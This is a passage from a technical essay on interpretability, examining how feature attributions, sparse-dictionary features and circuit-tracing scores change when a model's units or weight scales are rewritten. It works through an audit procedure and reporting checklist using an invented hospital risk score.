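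This could matter for one of the survey's comparisons. In a benchmark that steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language, directions computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and a dictionary-based method scored 42.3, both at a strength of 5. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers and selected their settings differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using a dictionary. The shared strength doesn't make the comparison much fairer either. Two strengths of 5 are equal pushes only if the directions have equal length, and an equal push has less effect on a longer residual vector. Giving the length of the push as a percentage of the typical length of h would avoid both problems.

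### How the scale of the activations affects which features emerge

A dictionary also inherits the scale of the activations it learns from. For one feature with a unit-length direction and a true size of h, training minimises

(h − z)² + λ·z

The best activation is z = max(0, h − λ/2). With λ = 0.4, a feature of size 1 gets an activation of 0.8, and a feature of size 0.15 gets 0.

Suppose we train with the same λ on an equivalent network whose residual stream values are ten times as large. The feature sizes are now 10 and 1.5, and the dictionary's activations are 9.8 and 1.3. In the old scale these activations are 0.98 and 0.13, so the weak feature is now active. Multiplying the residual stream by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10, because the squared error grows by a factor of 100 and the penalty only by 10. To get the same dictionary from both networks, we have to multiply λ by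 10 as well or rescale both residual streams to a standard size before training.

Changing the sparsity level can greatly affect which features a dictionary finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where each reconstruction could use a fixed number K of features. The dictionary recovered 98.4% of the true features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. A dictionary with a fixed K has no λ, so multiplying all its inputs by 10 wouldn't affect its best solution. The experiment illustrates only the effect of the sparsity level, which the input scale helps set in dictionaries with a penalty.

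Stretching some coordinates more than others affects both kinds of dictionary. If one coordinate is ten times as large, its errors count a hundred times as much in the squared error, so training uses more features to reconstruct it. An equivalent network can have such stretched coordinates in its hidden ReLU units and in its head outputs before the output projection. In the residual stream, the normalisation usually allows only rotations and a common scale factor. A rotation keeps all lengths and errors the same, so the best dictionary rotates with it. Dictionaries for the residual stream therefore usually depend less on the choice of equivalent network than dictionaries for hidden units do.

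### Scores used in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses such features to draw a graph of how a model produces an answer, with features as nodes and their influence on each other as edges. The same calculations show which numbers in such a graph depend on the features' scales:

| Score | Depends on feature scale? |
|---|---|
| Feature activation, zᵢ | Yes |
| Activation × gradient of the answer's score | No |
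| IG from a converted reference activation | No |
| Change in the answer when the feature is set to zero | No |
| Weight connecting two features | Yes, on both scales |
| Source activation × that weight | Yes, on the target's scale |
| The same as a share of everything entering the target | No |

One feature's contribution to another is measured in units of the target feature's activation, so rescaling the target can change which contributions pass a fixed threshold. Suppose feature T receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two sources, and feature U receives 2 from a third. An analyst who keeps all contributions above 1.5 keeps the 3 and the 2. If we multiply T's activation by 10, the contributions to T become 30 and 10, and the analyst keeps all three. If we instead divide it by 10, the analyst keeps only the contribution to U.

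The 75% and 25% shares of T's two sources stay the same throughout. Multiplying each edge by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the edge's target would also work, because all the edges would then be in units of that score.

The survey describes sparse feature circuits, a 2025 method with extra nodes for the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that no feature explains. Rescaling the features does not change this error. However, none of these invariant scores makes the features unique. Brzozowski and Chung note that two dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds often contain different features, and rescaling cannot turn one dictionary into the other.

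### Are the rewritten models realistic?

An obvious objection is that training doesn't produce the scales used in these audits. Kim measured the imbalance in eight public language and image classifiers by dividing the longer of each head's two matrices by the shorter:

| Pair of matrices | Typical ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Value and output projection | 1.09 | 1.43 |

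Factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would balance all of them. The mildest audits used factors from 0.5 to 2, well outside this range.

The way networks are trained helps explain the balance. When scaling one matrix can be cancelled by scaling another, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between their squared lengths constant. Two matrices that start out with small, equal lengths therefore stay nearly equal in length as they grow. Penalties on large weights also favor balance, because for a fixed product of the lengths, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs, and the summary measures of imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places.

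Some of the audits' results support the objection. Kim removed heads from a RoBERTa model over four rounds, starting once from the original weights and once from balanced ones. Removing the top-ranked heads left an accuracy of 68.63% in both cases, and removing the lowest-ranked heads left 89.22% and 88.24%, respectively. When the weights were rewritten with large factors, removing the top-ranked heads left 82.11%. For this model, the imbalance left by training made little difference. Asiaee's two scores were nearly tied on unscaled networks, which also supports the objection.

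Karasan's results also suggest that trained coordinates differ from randomly rotated ones. Rotation lowered the component count in 5,025 of 7,500 cases and raised it in 1,238. If the trained coordinates were no different, it should raise the count about as often as it lowers it. Karasan relates the drop to variance spreading more evenly over the coordinates. That explanation is doubtful, because in the theorem about parallel analysis an even spread allows more components.

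Engineers routinely rewrite models. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which works badly if a few values are much larger than the rest, so several tools first shift scale between parts of the model. Kim lists one that evens out the weight ranges of adjacent layers and another, SmoothQuant, that moves scale from activations into weights. SliceGPT rotates the hidden vectors before deleting rows and columns. Karasan adds QuaRot and SpinQuant, which rotate the residual stream. Each of these rescalings and rotations preserves the model's function before any rounding or deletion.

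The reply is strongest for rotations, because Karasan's combine Hadamard matrices with random sign flips, much as QuaRot's do. A component count from a model prepared for quantisation could well differ from the original's. The reply is weaker for the head-by-head factors of up to 10 in Kim's main audits. Both researchers applied their own rewrites instead of running a model through one of these tools, so their results don't measure how much a standard compression pipeline would change a ranking of heads.

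Raw gradient lengths and variances are probably less erratic in a newly trained model than the most extreme results suggest. Their meaning still depends on the history of the weights, which someone who downloads a model may not know. When an invariant score such as activation × gradient takes about as much computation, there is little reason to risk using the raw measures.

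## How to test an interpretability claim for dependence on units

A claim about input features can be tested in the same way as a claim about a network's internals, by changing the units, adjusting the model to match and computing the attributions again. The example here is the claim that creatinine is the most influential input to the invented risk score for hospital patients.

### The procedure

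1. Write the claim as a number, a ranking or a decision.
2. List each feature's scale type, which determines the changes that must not affect the claim.
3. Draw a random change of that kind and compensate for it in the model's first layer.
4. Check that the predictions agree up to rounding.
5. Recompute the attributions, converting the baseline, noise level and background data too.
6. Compare the values, the ranking, the top few features and the decision.
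7. Repeat many times, and report the worst result as well as the median.

In pseudocode, for features on ratio and interval scales:

```
old = attribute(f, x, baseline, background, noise, seed)

repeat 200 times:
    for each feature i:
        c[i] = random factor between 0.01 and 100
        d[i] = random shift if i is on an interval scale, else 0
    T(z) = c*z + d
    f_new(z) = f((z - d) / c)

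    for z in x, baseline and every row of background:
        stop if |f_new(T(z)) - f(z)| > tolerance

    new = attribute(f_new, T(x), T(baseline), T, c*noise, seed)
    record changes in values, ranking, top k and decision

report the median and the worst case
```

"Most influential" can mean several things, so step 1 has to name the method, the output and the patient. For the gradient, the claim becomes that the score's slope for this patient is larger for creatinine than for pressure or temperature. The decision based on the claim could be to have a nurse repeat whichever measurement ranks first. If a claim compares several methods, they must all explain the same output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) follows this rule when it compares SHAP with gradient-based methods.

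The scale types in step 2 allow these changes:

| Scale type | Example | Change to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Blood pressure, creatinine | Multiply by c > 0 |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by c > 0 and add d |
| Ordinal | Pain rating | New numbers in the same order |
| Categories | Blood group | Any renumbering |
| Count | Number of medicines | None |

Features that share a unit, such as the pixels of a photograph, should get the same c and d. Giving each pixel its own c and d is a stricter test, which also covers preprocessing such as subtracting each pixel's mean.

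The pseudocode puts a unit converter in front of the model, which works even for decision trees. For methods that work backwards layer by layer, such as LRP, it is safer to edit the first layer's weights and biases instead, because an extra layer can change the attributions even if the function stays the same.

How closely the predictions must agree depends on the model. The code in *Same Function, Different Gradients* stops the audit if any class score changes by more than 0.01 or if more than one prediction in a thousand flips. Those limits suit large networks in single precision. For a small model in double precision, any difference above a millionth suggests a mistake.

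Step 5 multiplies the baseline by c and then adds d, but it multiplies noise levels, kernel widths and step sizes by c without adding d. For example, a standard deviation of 0.6 °C becomes 1.08 °F, not 33.08 °F.

### Testing the claim about creatinine

Suppose we record pressure in kilopascals, creatinine in µmol/L and temperature in Fahrenheit. The patient's readings become 20.0, 159 and 102.2, and the model, adjusted for the new units, gives the same score as before.

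| Method and units | Pressure | Creatinine | Temperature | Creatinine's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, old units | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gradient, new units | 0.15 | 0.0057 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline, old units | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline, new units | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Gradient × input, old units | 3.0 | 0.9 | 11.7 | 3 |
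| Gradient × input, new units | 3.0 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 3 |

Creatinine falls from first place to last in the gradient ranking when the units change, so the nurse would repeat the temperature measurement instead of the creatinine test, and the claim fails the test. Creatinine comes last in the difference-form ranking in every unit, so there the claim is false but doesn't depend on the units.

Pressure and temperature both have an attribution of 0.6, so rounding error can change their order. A change in rank should count as evidence of dependence on units only if the gap between the attributions is larger than the rounding error.

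A test that compared only rankings would miss the rise in temperature's gradient × input attribution, and a test that summarized the values in a single number might miss it too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) uses cosine similarity to compare explanations before and after a transformation that doesn't affect the prediction, such as shifting a heart recording in time. Its framework excludes tabular data, but cosine similarity is also easy to compute for the risk score. If we switch temperature from Celsius to kelvin, the cosine similarity between the old and new gradient × input attributions is 0.97, although temperature's attribution grows eightfold.

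Crabbé and van der Schaar can also make an explanation more invariant by averaging it over the transformations. Averaging doesn't stop gradients from depending on units. If we rescale a feature by random factors between 0.01 and 100, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average slope is about 11 times the slope in the starting unit, so it still depends on that unit. Their theory assumes a finite set of transformations, but there are infinitely many possible units.

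The median result can hide a failure too. If we draw a separate factor for each feature in the same way, we can calculate how often creatinine ranks first by the gradient:

| Range of factors | Creatinine ranks first | Its worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 80% | 2 |
| 0.25 to 4 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.125 to 10 | 60% | 3 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 50% | 3 |

With the mildest factors, the median result supports the claim, and only the worst case shows that the claim depends on the units. *Same Function, Different Gradients* recommends the first three ranges for hidden weights. Input units can differ by more. Converting creatinine takes a factor of 88.4 and converting grams to milligrams takes 1,000, so the range should cover the units people use.

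Random draws can also miss a rare failure. If a claim fails for 3% of possible changes, 100 draws will all miss it about 5% of the time. Manually adding the units commonly used in practice is therefore worthwhile.

### Traps

**Hidden preprocessing** can make the test fail or pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the software caps creatinine at 20 to catch typing errors. In µmol/L, nearly every patient is above 20, so the predictions change and the test stops at step 4. But step 4 checks only the model, so it would not detect a cap inside the explanation tool. A tool that standardises the inputs before it computes gradients would pass in every unit, because its results are standardised effects, which depend on the population rather than the units.

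**A penalty on large coefficients** can also make attributions depend on units. If a tool fits a linear model to raw readings and penalises the absolute size of each slope, the penalty on creatinine's slope is 88.4 times smaller in µmol/L than in mg/dL, so the fit shrinks the same relationship less. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) ran LIME with and without such a penalty on a simple weighted sum in *XAI-Units*, a benchmark of networks with known attributions. Without the penalty, LIME recovered the known attributions to three decimal places, but with it the mean squared error was 0.005. The experiment didn't change any units, but it shows that the penalty affects attributions even for a linear model.

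**The software may not follow the published method.** Lee and colleagues built a classifier in which some features add the same amount to every class's logit and therefore don't affect any probability. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but Captum's default version gave them a mean squared attribution of 62.9. This fell to 0.99 when they explained the logits instead of the probabilities, and to zero when they also applied the normalisation that the DeepLIFT paper recommends. Captum had applied that normalisation to the probabilities instead of the logits.

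**Zero baselines** are easy to overlook because Captum uses zeros when the user omits the baseline, which its *Layer Attribution* documentation lists as an optional argument. The patient's prediction is the same in both units, but 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Adding up the attributions reveals the problem, since with an all-zero baseline, IG's attributions for the risk score sum to 15.6 points in Celsius and 20.9 in Fahrenheit.

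Many convolutional networks pad an image with zeros before the first layer. If we shift all the pixel values, we have to shift the padding too, or the new biases won't compensate correctly near the edges.

**Rounding** causes little error when we multiply by a moderate factor, but a large shift can erase digits. Single precision stores about seven digits. If we move the zero of the temperature scale by 100 million degrees, the patient's reading should be 100,000,039, but the computer stores 100,000,040. This adds a degree to the temperature and 0.3 points to the score. When we change only the scale, multiplying by a power of two avoids rounding because computers store numbers in binary.

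**Random sampling** can change attributions in a way that looks like a dependence on units. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* warns that the SHAP library silently samples 100 rows from any larger background dataset unless the user raises the limit. If creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.4 mg/dL, its average over 100 patients varies by about 0.04 mg/dL between samples, which moves its attribution by about 0.02 points. Using the same rows in every run prevents this. Running the test once with a new random seed but the same units also helps, because it shows how much the attributions vary without a change of unit.

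**Normalising the attributions before comparing them** hides any factor they share, such as the 255 from rescaling every pixel. This normalisation is optional and off by default in the input invariance test in Quantus. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), who created Quantus, warn that different preprocessing and normalisation can lead to different or even contrasting evaluation results.

**Retraining** on converted data tests something else, and step 4 will usually reject the new model.

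### What to do after a failure

One response is to reject the claim. Creatinine has the largest gradient in the risk score because it is expressed in mg/dL, so the gradient ranking is no reason to call it the most influential input.

We can also restate the claim to include its unit, as in "the score rises by 0.5 points per mg/dL of creatinine", but the restated claim no longer ranks the features.

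To keep a ranking, we have to justify which changes in the features we treat as equivalent. If we compare changes of one standard deviation in each feature, creatinine ranks first in the dialysis unit and second on the general ward, so the claim has to name the population. If we instead compare a change in creatinine with changes of 10 mmHg in blood pressure and 1 °C in temperature, creatinine ranks first only if its change is larger than 0.6 mg/dL. Reporting this threshold lets a doctor judge whether the comparison is fair.

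Agreeing to use mg/dL everywhere would make the gradient ranking reproducible, but would not justify it. For hidden weights, however, *Same Function, Different Gradients* says a score may still be usable with a similar stated convention if a decision changes only under the most extreme rescaling. If the decision changes under mild rescaling, the paper recommends balancing the weights first or using an invariant score.

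To test a claim about hidden neurons or attention heads, we replace the scale types in step 2 with the exact rewrites that the architecture allows. If it allows none, the paper advises reporting that and stopping, because an approximate rewrite would change the network's function as well as the scale.

### Checking that attributions respond to the model

A method that gives every feature an attribution of 1 passes every invariance test, as does one that ranks the features alphabetically. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a second test should change what the model computes and check whether the attributions change too.

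If we double creatinine's weight in the risk score from 0.5 to 1.0, its attribution in the difference form should rise from 0.4 to 0.8 while the other two stay at 0.6. This would also make the original claim true. If we set the weight to zero, the attribution should fall to zero. The constant method fails both checks.

Sarpong and Commey describe two randomization tests for trained networks. One replaces the weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the attributions should change substantially. Methods also need to be tested with shifted or rescaled inputs, because they can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Guided Backprop gave the same heatmaps when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values, but it fails the random-weights test. Raw gradients pass the random-weights test but depend on the units. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet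 Example All Metrics* lists both an input invariance test and a random-weights test, but users have to write a rescaling test themselves.

Sarpong and Commey also call the random-weights and shuffled-labels tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, the sign-reversed method f(r) − f(x) responds to every change in the prediction but has the wrong sign. Catching this error requires a model for which we know the right answer.

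### Benchmarks with known answers

Most of the XAI-Units tests for tabular data pair artificial data with a small handmade network, so researchers know exactly how each feature affects the output. The tests cover behaviours such as interactions between features, features that cancel each other and Boolean rules. None of them converts a feature to another unit and adjusts the model to compensate.

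The classifier that revealed the DeepLIFT problem tests one arbitrary scale, the zero point of the logits. For the inputs, however, most of the known answers rely on a baseline of zero. In the weighted-sum test, the correct attribution is the weight times the feature's value, which is gradient × input. By that standard, the correct attribution for the patient's temperature would be 11.7 in Celsius and 93.6 in kelvin, so the benchmark would give gradient × input a perfect score in both units.

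The zero baseline also undermines the test for "pertinent negatives", which are features whose zero value matters. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, which should get a nonzero attribution because it means the heart has stopped. But their formula for the correct attribution compares each feature with zero, so a heart rate of zero always gets an attribution of zero.

Lee and colleagues designed the package so that others can add tests. A test for dependence on units could pair each handmade network with a copy whose weights are adjusted to offset a change of units, convert the baseline to the new units, and require the same attributions from both networks.

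### The ten-item reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Most of its items have some bearing on units:

| Item | What to report | Bearing on units |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | Gives the output unit, such as log-odds |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Shows whether the values are shares or absolute values |
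| R3 | Baseline | Each value needs a unit |
| R4 | How the method removes or perturbs features | Noise levels and distances need units |
| R5 | Path or sampling plan | A straight path on one scale can be curved on another |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied | The survey's list lacks affine scale invariance |
| R7 | Approximation and random seeds | Helps separate sampling noise from a unit effect |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Includes the random-weights test |
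| R9 | Faithfulness or stability measure | Noise and distances need units |
| R10 | Known failure modes | The survey's list lacks dependence on units |

The checklist has no item for the units of the inputs or for the preprocessing between the recorded value and the model. The survey's own example of a completed checklist, for an explanation of a credit-risk model with 14 features, reports a faithfulness score for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but doesn't state whether the features are standardised. If the model takes raw values, that is ten cents of income but ten percentage points of the debt-to-income ratio. If the features are standardised, it is a tenth of a standard deviation for each.

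Infidelity, the faithfulness measure in that example, can't replace a unit test either. It multiplies each attribution by a random change in the feature and compares the total with the change in the prediction. This calculation suits attributions that are slopes, so the gradient of the risk score gets a perfect infidelity of zero in every unit, even though its ranking of the features depends on the units. When creatinine switches from mg/dL to µmol/L, the attributions from the difference form stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, but their infidelity rises from 0.0044 to 0.0058 with noise of 0.1 in each feature's own unit.

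An eleventh item could ask for each input's unit, zero point and preprocessing, along with the result of the unit test. For the risk score, a hospital could write: "The inputs are in mmHg, mg/dL and °C, with no preprocessing. Attributions are in points, relative to a patient at 120 mmHg, 1.0 mg/dL and 37 °C. In 200 random changes of unit, with factors from 0.01 to 100, no attribution changed by more than rounding error, and creatinine ranked third every time."
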